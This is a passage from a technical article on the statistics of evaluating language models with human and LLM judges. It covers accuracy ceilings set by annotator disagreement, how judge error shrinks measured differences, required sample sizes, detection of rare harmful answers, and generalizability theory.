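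This formula does not leave out the designer being scored. When the five designers split 3–2 on a pair, it gives a score of 60%, because three of the five are in the majority. If one of those three is left out, the other four are tied 2–2. If one of the two in the minority is left out, the other four vote 3–1 against that designer. Counting a tie as half a match, the true leave-one-out accuracy is 30% on such pairs and about 60% over the whole dataset. Five designers who voted by coin toss would score 69% on the paper's formula and 50% on true leave-one-out accuracy.

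The same vote splits imply that two designers agreed 57.6% of the time, so a judge scored against one designer's label could reach 69.5% at most. A judge scored against a panel's majority can score higher because a majority of five varies less than a single vote. If designers in general split 69.5–30.5 on every pair, a judge that always picked the more popular image would match a panel of five 83% of the time. A model trained on these designers' labels might also learn their personal tastes. An accuracy above 0.78 would therefore be a good reason to check for leaks, but not proof that a leak occurred.

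No system came close to it. Nine existing models scored between 0.499 and 0.543, and a model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' votes scored 0.611. Even on pairs where all five designers agreed, the trained model was right only 65.3% of the time, so disagreement among the designers explains little of its shortfall.

Small panels of annotators make the accuracy ceiling uncertain. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows this with a dataset in which about 3.4 annotators labeled the emotion in each text. With so few labels, chance alone often produces a clear majority, which makes people seem to agree more than they do. Taking the votes at face value gives a ceiling of 74% for seven emotion categories, while one method of correcting for small panels gives 61%. A typical classifier is also about 61% accurate on these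 data, so it has about 13 points of room for improvement under the first estimate and essentially none under the second. Preference datasets with three or four labels per pair face the same problem.

### Checking a 91.8% accuracy on HH-RLHF

Some reported accuracies seem to exceed the ceiling. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model labels most preference pairs and people correct only the labels most likely to be wrong. The paper's reward model reached 91.8% accuracy on HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's 2022 project. If 63% is a fair estimate of agreement in that project, no model should score above 75.5% against the dataset's human labels.

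However, the test labels were human labels that Xu and colleagues had altered. They believed that many of the originals were wrong, so they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of Reddit summaries. The altered labels served as the correct answers in every experiment.

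Human disagreement sets no ceiling on accuracy for labels from a reward model. A reward model always gives the same verdict on the same pair, so another model can in principle learn to copy it perfectly. If a quarter of the test labels were reversed, 91.8% accuracy on the resulting test set would mean between 67% and 83% accuracy on the original labels. If the model erred equally often on reversed and unreversed labels, its accuracy on the originals would be about 71%, well below the ceiling based on human disagreement.

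The reversals may still have removed more errors than they added. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, models trained on the altered labels beat the same baseline 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for models trained on the original labels. But one model changed the labels and another judged the results, and the two may share biases that people don't have.

### Why do people disagree?

Xu and colleagues treated a label that the reward model could not predict as a probable mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues instead looked for the reasons annotators disagreed.

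Diverging pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, both of which draw mostly on real users' requests. Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of ten causes of divergence from 100 such pairs in each dataset. Three of them then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each. The table shows the share of diverging pairs with each cause, and a pair can have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
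|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
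| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other had 53, so it is easy to see why people would disagree about which was better. Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input, which are both sensible ways to read the request.

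The researchers inferred these causes, though, rather than getting them from the annotators. The three researchers agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. They also studied only diverging pairs. Answers often differ in length even when everyone prefers the same one, so finding a length difference in a diverging pair does not show that it caused the disagreement. The study makes a good case that many disagreements have reasonable explanations, but its percentages are rough.

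### What reward models and LLM judges do with contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. The gap between two answers' scores was similar whether people agreed or disagreed on which was better, though ideally it would be large when they agreed and small when they didn't. For a model trained on HelpSteer2's averaged ratings, the average gap was 1.57 points on pairs with a clear preference, 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on those where each answer had a strong supporter. Pairs that most annotators considered tied had a gap of 0.86. Training on every individual label, instead of one combined label per pair, did not solve the problem.

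The researchers also tested whether a small gap could identify the strongly contested pairs. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair is ranked as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one, so 0.5 is chance. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted preferences just as well. So the text of the answers contains some information about whether people will disagree, but not much.

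An LLM judge with the Arena-Hard prompt named a winner in 73.1% of MultiPref pairs with a clear preference and 73.8% of diverging pairs. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call diverging pairs ties. But naming a winner on a 3–1 split is correct if the evaluator wants the majority's choice, and misleading if readers take it to mean that people clearly prefer one answer.

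The judge also had consistent preferences on questions that divide people. When annotators disagreed about whether the model should have refused, the judge preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the other answer 18% of the time. When both answers were refusals, it preferred ones that offered a solution or suggested professional help, while plain statements of inability lost 71% of the time. When a prompt had several possible meanings, answers that covered more than one of them averaged 8.48 out of 10, and answers that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94.

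Zhang and colleagues used one of their models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time. A model will therefore lose points on such prompts if it refuses whenever a sizable minority of people would want it to, even if that policy is reasonable.

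### When both answers are acceptable

People may also give different verdicts because they find both options reasonable but must choose one. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. They compare forced choice, where a rater picks a single option, with a response set, where the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply.

When raters must choose between two answers, their votes don't show whether they would have accepted both. Suppose 60 people choose answer A and 40 choose B. This could mean that 60 find only A acceptable and 40 find only B acceptable. It could also mean that 20 find only A acceptable, while the other 80 would accept either and chose at random. Both cases produce the same votes on average, but in the second nobody objects to A. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one cannot infer from forced choices what raters find acceptable, even if raters never make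 mistakes, unless the options include "both".

An evaluator may choose the wrong judge when labels do not record every answer that people would accept. In one case study, people had rated online comments for toxicity, and "not toxic" shared a category with "hard to say". The researchers varied their assumption about how many people who chose this category would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of five judges, making the same decision as people about whether to block a comment 61% of the time. If 40% would have, its rate fell to 42%, while Mistral Small's rose from 6% to 100%. Claude ranked first on the usual measure of agreement in both cases. The example is extreme, since Mistral Small seems from these figures to have called nearly everything toxic.

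The final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that judges selected through forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected through validation with response sets.

Simple slips by raters did less harm in the researchers' simulations. They lower every judge's measured agreement, so they usually don't change the judges' ranking. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than any other change the researchers tried, but a single rating matched the results of three if the options covered every case.

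### Noise or real difference?

When 100 people split 60–40, the 40 may have missed something that the other 60 saw, or they may want something else. People who train reward models usually assume the first explanation, and there is evidence for it. When OpenAI's researchers discussed pairs of summaries before voting, their agreement rose to about 95%, so many of their disagreements must have been oversights or misunderstandings. People also contradict themselves on difficult pairs, which a fixed difference in taste would not explain.

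Some differences between people's judgments seem to be stable. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, annotators labeled some tweets twice, and they agreed with themselves more than with each other in all but one dataset, which contained many low-quality labels. If all disagreement were passing noise, people would agree with their own earlier labels no more often than with other people's, although memory could account for part of the difference.

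Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking for cycles, in which a panel's majority prefers image A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random votes would produce a cycle on 21% of prompts. The actual rates were between 6% and 15%, which the researchers take as evidence of a weak shared ranking blurred by individual noise. They conclude that the designers did not belong to factions with opposing tastes. That conclusion is too strong, because if three designers always ranked the images one way and two always ranked them the opposite way, the majority would follow the three and there would be no cycles.

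Collecting more pairwise votes will not always help. Some reward models learn both the average quality of each answer and how much opinions of it vary, but Fang and colleagues prove that pairwise votes cannot determine the scale of either. If an answer leads by 1 point on average and opinions of the difference have a standard deviation of 2, it wins 69% of the votes, and doubling both numbers leaves that share unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this by also labelling each answer separately, for example as good, average or bad.

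Disagreement in most preference data probably comes from both consistent differences in taste and lapses of attention, in proportions that nobody has measured well. The accuracy ceiling is the same either way, because it is calculated only from how the votes split. This assumes that the judge gives the same verdict for everyone. If people's tastes differ consistently, a judge that knows who is asking could beat the ceiling, but no judge can predict a passing lapse of attention.

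The estimate of how often the judge picks the majority's answer also holds whether disagreement is noise or reflects real differences between people, but its meaning changes. If disagreement is noise and people are right more often than not, the majority is a good guide to which answer is better. If each person has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of 25 about 98%. If the same 70–30 split reflects real differences, the majority is just the larger group, and asking more people only measures the split more precisely.

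Sensitivity, specificity and J require a single correct verdict. When disagreement comes from noise, there can still be one, but it is harder to find. When people's preferences really differ, evaluators have to choose what counts as correct, such as the majority's view or that of a particular group of users. The choice between vote share and majority share also depends on why people disagree. Suppose model A gets 70% of the votes on every prompt. If the other 30% are mistakes, A is better on every prompt, and its majority share of 100% is the right summary. If they are real preferences, nearly a third of users prefer the other model, and only the vote share reflects this.

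Zhang and colleagues recommend that general benchmarks leave out contested prompts. This makes sense if the disagreement is noise, because such prompts add little information. But if the disagreement reflects real differences in preference, the benchmark will not test cases where a model has to choose between users who want different things. Leaving contested prompts out of WildBench would remove many of the prompts on which some models refuse and others comply, which are among the most important for evaluating alignment.

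## How does judge error shrink differences and raise sample sizes?

Suppose an evaluator treats the majority's view as correct, and most people prefer model A's answer on 60% of prompts. A judge that is right 75% of the time, whichever model should win, will pick A on 75% of the prompts A should win and 25% of those it should lose. A's reported win rate is therefore 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Although the judge favours neither model, A's lead over an even split halves from 10 points to 5. Statisticians call this effect attenuation.

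### From error rates to a smaller difference

Let x be the true rate of whatever the judge looks for, such as wins for model A or answers that break a safety rule. The judge says yes to a share of the true cases equal to its sensitivity. It also wrongly says yes to a share of the other cases equal to 1 − specificity. Therefore

observed rate = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

and, because J = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

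observed rate = (1 − specificity) + J × x

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, the constant disappears when one subtracts one model's rate from the other's:

observed difference = J × true difference

In the opening example, sensitivity and specificity are both 75%, so J is 0.5 and the lead halves.

The constant still matters for interpreting a single rate. Lee and colleagues consider a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, so J is 0.6. A model that is right 40% of the time scores 54%, because the judge wrongly accepts many more answers than it wrongly rejects. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The two kinds of error cancel only at a true rate of 75%. *Estimating and Correcting for Misclassification Error in Empirical Textual Research* calls the effect of such an imbalance directional bias, and distinguishes it from attenuation.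 When the judge has the same error rates for both models, the directional bias affects their scores largely alike, and the 50-point difference between them shrinks to 30. If the judge is more lenient towards one model, the formula no longer holds, and the measured difference can be too large or have the wrong sign.

Random error makes real differences harder to detect, but it cannot create a difference between two equally good models, because J times zero is zero. It therefore doesn't raise the rate of false positives in a significance test. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found too many false positives in tests on raw judge scores, so those judges' errors can't have been purely random.

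### When a judge reports a larger lead than the voters

J shrinks a lead in majority share. Compared with vote share, a judge's lead can actually be too large.

Suppose people split 65–35 on every prompt, and the larger group prefers model A's answer on 70% of prompts. A's vote share is 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 35%, or 56%. A judge that always picks the majority's answer gives A a 70% win rate, which puts A 20 points above an even split instead of 6. Even a judge that matches the majority only 75% of the time gives A 60%, which is still above its vote share.

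In general, if every prompt has the same margin m between the two camps, then

vote-share lead = m × majority-share lead

judge's lead = J × majority-share lead

The judge's lead is larger than the voters' whenever J is greater than m. A randomly chosen voter is in effect a judge of the majority's view with a J of m, which here is only 0.3. It can therefore take fewer verdicts from a moderately good LLM judge than votes from people to show which model most people prefer.

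Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found that for some pairs of models, two LLM judges needed fewer comparisons than human votes did to identify the model people preferred. They had five LLM judges reassess 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, each with one visitor's vote, and studied 23 pairs of models whose human win rates were at least 10 points from 50%. For each pair, they drew random samples of 25, 50 and 100 comparisons and looked for the smallest size at which 95% of samples favoured the same model as the full set of human votes. Human votes needed at least 50 comparisons for eight pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30 with individual votes, yet they needed only 25 comparisons for 22 pairs. They failed at every size on the other one.

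This comparison somewhat favours the judges. Each judge's verdict combined two calls, one for each order of the answers, and judges could return ties, which count as half a win and make the average steadier. The human votes contained no ties. The other three judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, did much worse, failing at every sample size on 6, 8 and 16 of the 23 pairs respectively. Han and Kim note that these judges' win rates were either too close to 50% or on the wrong side of it. Random error can explain a win rate close to 50%, but one that stays on the wrong side as the sample grows points to bias.

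### What noise does to correlations

Researchers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with human scores. Noise in either set weakens the correlation, by an amount that the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judge's scores × reliability of the human scores)

If the true correlation between judge and human scores is 0.9, the judge's reliability is 0.8 and the human scores' reliability is 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.57. This drop makes the judge look mediocre, but it comes mostly from noise in the human scores.

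The formula assumes that the errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. If the judge and the people make the same mistakes, for example by favoring confident answers, the observed correlation can be higher than the formula allows. The two reliabilities and the correlation must also come from the same kind of items. As Zhu's simulation showed, reliability depends on how much the items vary, so a coefficient from another dataset could make the correction badly wrong.

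Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, studied human scores that were extremely noisy. US workers gave 45,796 ratings to AI answers on tasks from occupations in which they had experience, using a nine-point scale where 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 of these ratings, and also compared average scores for whole occupations.

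To see how reliable the workers' occupation averages were, they randomly split the raters in each occupation into two halves and correlated the halves' averages. Over 200 splits, the median correlation was only 0.049. Each half contains only half the raters, so researchers use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full group:

2 × 0.049 / (1 + 0.049) ≈ 0.093

By Spearman's formula, even perfect occupation scores would then have a correlation of at most √0.093, or about 0.30, with the workers' averages.

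Lyu and Thompson call this figure "assumption-dependent context" and warn against treating it as a universal ceiling. The estimate is very uncertain, since their interval for the correlation between halves runs from 0.010 to 0.087, which implies a maximum correlation between 0.14 and 0.40. The calculation also mixes disagreement between raters with differences between the tasks sampled from each occupation. A judge scores the same tasks as the workers, so its scores can reflect some of those task differences, and its correlation with the workers could exceed 0.30.

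One judge, a fine-tuned version of the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.254 with the workers' occupation averages. Dividing by the maximum of 0.30 suggests a true correlation of roughly 0.8, which would be excellent. But dividing by the ends of the interval around that maximum gives values from about 0.6 to an impossible 1.8, so the data are too noisy to show how good this judge is.

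Correlations with the occupation averages can still show that one way of using the model is worse than another. When the model saw several answers together, along with some examples, its correlation fell to 0.087. Both correlations use the same worker averages, so noise in those averages should weaken both by the same factor and can't explain the drop. A separate set of tasks and workers also showed a smaller but clear drop.

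Noise in the workers' ratings also can't explain why the judges' overall scores were so far from theirs. Workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Errors that average zero wouldn't shift a mean score, but the mean scores of all 33 configurations differed from the workers' by more than chance would explain.

The size of the attenuation is unknown for individual answers because each had only one rating, so there is no way to measure how often two workers would have agreed. The best judge ordered pairs of answers as the worker did 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.3% for a simple statistical model of the answers' words. Noisy ratings pull every judge's accuracy towards 50%, so the real difference may be larger than 1.5 points.

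### How many comparisons does an evaluation need?

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. By convention, researchers aim for at least 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) argued in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that researchers working on language models and related systems had largely ignored power. In their example, 65% of people prefer one of two dialogue systems. A study of 100 people has over 80% power to detect that preference, while a study of 25 has only about 30%.

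They also examined 117 comparisons based on human ratings, from 41 papers at a leading 2019 conference. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer. In their simulations, the most common design, with three raters and 100 items, could usually detect only very large differences, of a fifth of the rating scale or more.

The number of comparisons needed to tell a win rate from 50% follows from three steps:

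1. With n independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.5/√n.
2. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs an observed lead of at least 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the expected lead must be a further 0.84 standard errors above this threshold, or 2.80 in total.
3. If the true lead over 50% is δ, the judge's expected lead is Jδ. Setting Jδ equal to 2.80 × 0.5/√n and solving for n gives

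n ≈ 1.96 / (δ²J²)

The 1.96 here is 2.80² × 0.25. That it matches the 1.96 in the significance test is a coincidence.

| True lead over 50% | J = 1 (always right) | J = 0.7 (right 85% of the time) | J = 0.5 (right 75% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4,906 | 10,011 | 19,622 |
| 5 points | 785 | 1,602 | 3,140 |
| 10 points | 196 | 400 | 785 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of comparisons needed, and so does halving J, so n verdicts from a noisy judge carry about as much information as J²n verdicts from a perfect one. Replacing Card and colleagues' 100 people with 100 verdicts from a judge with a J of 0.5 would make the study about as informative as the one with 25 people, and its power would fall to roughly 30%.

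The J in the table depends on how often the judge matches the majority, which few studies measure well. GPT-4's published agreement with people on MT-Bench is consistent with it matching the majority on 79% to 100% of pairs, so its J could be between 0.58 and 1. Detecting a 5-point lead could then take between 785 and about 2,300 comparisons.

Developers usually can't choose the number of prompts, because they use an existing benchmark. Solving the formula for the difference gives the smallest one they can detect, 1.40/(J√n). The table lists this minimum detectable difference for the prompt counts of three common benchmarks.

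| Prompts | J = 1 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (MT-Bench) | 15.7 points | 22.4 points | 31.3 points |
| 500 (Arena-Hard) | 6.3 points | 8.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 805 (AlpacaEval) | 4.9 points | 7.1 points | 9.9 points |

With 500 prompts and a J of 0.5, an evaluation has an 80% chance of detecting model A's lead if A's true win rate is 62.5%, but only about a 20% chance if it is 55%. A result of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good. Dividing the measured lead by J corrects its expected size but widens the margin of error by the same factor, so it doesn't make the evaluation any better at detecting a difference.

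Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. Card and colleagues warn that such results tend to exaggerate the true difference and sometimes reverse it. Suppose model A's true lead is 5 points and a judge with a J of 0.5 compares 100 pairs. The expected lead is 2.5 points, but an observed lead must be at least about 10 points to be significant. Any significant lead for A will therefore be at least twice its true lead, even though judge error shrinks leads on average. About one significant result in 11 will favour the wrong model, compared with about one in 110 for a perfect judge on the same 100 pairs.

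Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave a more general formula for comparing two models that answer the same questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference in average score to be detected, and ω² measures how much the gap between the models' expected scores varies from question to question. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's score varies when it answers the same question again, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers sampled from each. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000.

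Lee and colleagues point out that this approach assumes the judge's grades are correct. If the judge makes random errors, the expected difference shrinks from δ to Jδ. With a J of 0.5, Miller's example would need about 3,900 questions if those errors added no variance. They usually add some, which raises the number further.

### Pairing, ties and clusters

When a judge compares two models' answers directly, the comparison is already paired because both models answer the same prompt. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare each model with a fixed baseline, so the difference between two models is one win rate minus the other, and both rates contain sampling error. If these errors were independent, the smallest difference in win rates detectable with a perfect judge would be 8.9 percentage points for 500 prompts and 7.0 for 805.

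The errors are correlated because both models tend to do well against the baseline on the same prompts. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each prompt and then the standard error of those differences, so that variation common to both models cancels. If the verdicts on the two models have a correlation of 0.5, this method halves the variance and lowers the detectable differences to 6.3 and 4.9 points.

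A noisy judge removes much of the benefit of pairing. If its errors on the two models are independent, the correlation between its verdicts is the true correlation multiplied by J². With a J of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.125, and pairing lowers the smallest detectable difference on 500 prompts only from 17.7 points to 16.6.

How ties are counted affects the reported lead more than it affects statistical power. Suppose A wins 38% of comparisons, loses 32% and ties 30%. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a score of 53%. Leaving ties out gives a win rate of 54.3% but uses 30% fewer comparisons. In a significance test, the larger lead and the smaller sample almost exactly cancel out.

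Letting an unsure judge call a tie helps. Suppose a judge is right on 70% of pairs, wrong on 10% and unsure on the rest. If it has to guess when unsure, it will be right on 80% of pairs overall, for a J of 0.6. If it calls ties instead, the expected lead is the same but the scores vary less, so the evaluation needs about 20% fewer comparisons. This assumes that the judge's guesses are no better than chance. If it would be right more than half the time on those pairs, forcing a choice adds some information.

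The sample-size formula also assumes that comparisons are independent, which fails when prompts come in groups. Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so the evaluation was only about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. The standard error grew by a factor of 1.9 on a mathematics benchmark that translates each problem into several languages, but by a factor of only 1.1 on another reading test.

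MT-Bench has the same problem on a smaller scale, because each of its 80 questions has a follow-up. If the verdicts on a question and its follow-up have a correlation of 0.5, the 160 verdicts carry about as much information as 107 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends and corrections for many comparisons. In its reanalysis of a public leaderboard, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after such a correction.

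### A second label or a new pair?

An evaluator collecting 1,000 human votes could get one on each of 1,000 pairs or two on each of 500. Using 1,000 pairs gives a more precise estimate of vote share. Votes vary with both the prompt and the person voting. A second vote on the same pair helps average out only the variation between people, while a vote on a new pair helps average out both.

How often people agree shows how much of the variance comes from differences between voters and how much from the choice of prompts. When two people agree 63% of the time, differences between voters on the same pair account for about 74% of the variance, if the overall vote is close to even. A second vote on every pair would then cut the variance by 37%, while doubling the number of pairs would cut it by 50%. When people agree 81% of the time, a second vote on every pair cuts the variance by only 19%, and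 no number of extra votes could cut it by more than 38%, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts.

Sampling more answers from the models has a similar limit. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, but even unlimited answers would not remove the variation between questions. Miller also warns against setting a model's temperature to zero to make its answers repeatable. In one example, this turns probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 into scores of exactly 0 or 1, which triples the smallest achievable variance. For the same reason, it may be better to record an LLM judge's probability for each answer, where available, instead of only its verdict.

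*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that labeling new items is usually more useful than getting second labels on the same items, even when the aim is to estimate majority share and several votes identify the majority better than one. Dorner and Hardt studied how to find the more accurate of two classifiers (programs that sort items into two categories), such as two reward models tested on human preferences, with a fixed budget of noisy labels. If each label is correct with probability q, the expected gap between the classifiers' scores is 2q − 1 times the true gap, which is the same shrinkage as J.

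If each label is right 75% of the time, a majority of three is right 84% of the time, which raises J from 0.5 to 0.69. Because sample size depends on J², one pair with three labels is worth about 1.9 pairs with one label each, but the same three labels could cover three pairs. Dorner and Hardt prove that for a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier. They also searched nearly five billion smaller cases numerically and found no exception.

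They do list some conditions under which the result can fail. The most relevant here is that unlabelled items may be expensive. A new pair needs two new answers and a suitable prompt, which experts may have to write. In the 75% example, three labels per pair become the better choice when preparing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a single label. Repeated labels are also needed to measure how much people disagree about a pair.

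Card and colleagues' recommendation to use more workers per item does not contradict Dorner and Hardt's finding. Card and colleagues simulated adding workers while keeping the number of items the same, so the total number of ratings grew. Dorner and Hardt compared ways of allocating a fixed number of labels.

The case for judging new pairs instead of re-judging old ones is even stronger with LLM judges. A second verdict from the same LLM repeats many of the errors in the first, so it removes less noise than a second person's vote would.

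### Rare behaviours

Safety evaluations often look for behaviour that happens in only a small share of answers. Even a judge with a high J can then make an evaluation need many more answers, because its false alarms outnumber the real cases.

Suppose a new training method halves the rate of harmful answers, from 1% to 0.5%. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so J is 0.85. It reports

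before: 5% + 0.85 × 1% = 5.85%

after: 5% + 0.85 × 0.5% ≈ 5.43%

When harmful answers fall by 50%, flagged answers fall by only 7%, because even before the change only about 15% of flagged answers are harmful.

For two separate samples of answers, the number needed per model, at the same error rate and power as before, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two reported rates. A perfect judge would need about 4,700 answers per model. This judge needs about 46,000. The smaller difference between the reported rates accounts for only a small part of the increase, since dividing by J² would raise 4,700 to about 6,500. Most of it comes from the false alarms, which make the number of flagged answers vary much more by chance.

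Raising the judge's specificity therefore reduces the required sample size far more than raising its sensitivity. If sensitivity rose to 100% and specificity stayed the same, the evaluation would still need about 37,000 answers per model. If specificity rose to 99% and sensitivity stayed the same, it would need about 13,000.

Pairing can also reduce the number of prompts needed. When both models answer the same prompts, Card and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which compares the number of prompts on which only the first model fails with the number on which only the second fails. If the judge's verdicts on the two models were independent, they would differ on 10.6% of prompts. But some prompts, such as medical questions about poisons, may trigger a false alarm whichever model answers, which would make the verdicts agree more often. If they differed on only 5% of prompts, about 22,000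 prompts would be enough.

Collot and colleagues advise choosing judges by J, but the importance of false alarms also qualifies this advice. In their 100,000 simulated choices between three judges, choosing by J picked the judge that ranked models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary accuracy. But the simulated models' violation rates were spread evenly between 1% and 50%, so violations were rare in only a few of the models.

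J measures how much of a true difference survives judge error, but when violations are rare, a judge with a lower J can be better at detecting that difference. In one example with a violation rate of 8.3%, Judge A had a J of 0.61 and Judge B, which raised fewer false alarms, had a J of 0.49. Either judge would need roughly 3,700 answers per model to detect a halving of that rate, because B's fewer false alarms make up for its lower J. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, B would need about a tenth fewer answers than A.

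## Why do more prompts not replace more judges?

The sample-size formulas for random error assume that a judge's mistakes don't depend on which model wrote the answer, but real judges often favour some models' answers over others'. Suppose that on unlimited prompts one LLM judge would put model A 6 points ahead of model B, while another would put B 2 points ahead. If an evaluator uses only the first judge, adding prompts will bring the estimate closer to 6 but will never reveal that the second judge would put B ahead.

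Generalizability theory deals with this kind of problem. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced it in 1963 for psychological and educational tests. It splits error by source, such as the rater, the question or the day of the test, whereas classical test theory puts everything except the true score into a single error term. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory's two phases. In a generalizability study, researchers vary several conditions and estimate how much variance comes from each. In a decision study, they use those estimates to predict how reliable a different design would be, such as one with twice as many raters.

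Researchers also have to decide what their result should generalize to. An evaluator who only wants to know which model GPT-4.1 prefers can treat that judge's peculiarities as part of the result. If GPT-4.1 stands in for any competent judge, those peculiarities are error. Rocha and colleagues stress that reliability is always relative to a stated set of conditions, which the theory calls a universe. Most readers of a benchmark score presumably want it to hold for more than one judge.

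### The part of the error that prompts cannot reduce

Suppose several judges score several models' answers to the same prompts. Each score is then a sum of parts:

score = overall average + model + prompt + judge + model-by-prompt + model-by-judge + prompt-by-judge + model-by-prompt-by-judge + rerun noise

The judge part is general leniency, which raises or lowers every model's score equally. The model-by-judge part is how much higher or lower a judge scores a particular model than that leniency and the model's overall quality would predict. The error in a comparison between two models follows in four steps:

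1. Both models answer the same prompts and face the same judges. Subtracting one model's score from the other's therefore cancels the overall average and the prompt, judge and prompt-by-judge parts.
2. Every new prompt brings a new model-by-prompt error, so averaging over n_p prompts divides that variance by n_p. The model-by-judge error stays the same until the judge changes, so its variance is divided only by the number of judges, n_j.
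3. The last two parts change with every combination of prompt and judge, and rerun noise also changes with each of the n_r repeats. The error variance of one model's score is therefore

V = σ²_mp/n_p + σ²_mj/n_j + σ²_mpj/(n_p n_j) + σ²_e/(n_p n_j n_r)

4. With one judge and unlimited prompts, only σ²_mj remains. If σ²_m is the variance between the models' true scores, reliability can rise no higher than

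single-judge limit = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mj)

Anand (2026) points out in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that this follows from standard formulas, but nobody had measured the limit for benchmarks that use LLM judges. For MT-Bench prompts, Anand's figures imply a variance of 0.044 between models and a model-by-judge variance of about 0.029, which gives a limit of 0.60. The model-by-prompt variance is about ten times the model-by-judge variance, but its contribution to the error shrinks with every added prompt. With one judge and MT-Bench's usual 80 prompts, the model-by-judge variance already makes up more than three quarters of the error variance.

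The table shows the minimum detectable differences that these variances imply, on a scale from 0 to 5 with one run per judge.

| Prompts | 1 judge | 2 judges | 4 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 320 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Unlimited | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

One judge on 320 prompts requires as many calls as four judges on 80 prompts, but the four judges can detect a much smaller difference.

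Anand calculates the minimum detectable difference as 1.96 × √(2V), which is the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant. A true difference of that size would reach significance only about half the time. For the 80% power used in the earlier sample-size calculations, Anand's figures should be about 1.4 times as large.

Ordinary confidence intervals leave out the model-by-judge part of the error, so they become more misleading as an evaluation grows. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found with Chatbot Arena data that nominal 95% intervals contained the right value less often as the number of comparisons rose. The intervals narrowed around a value that depended on the choice of judge and instructions.

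### Measuring the single-judge limit

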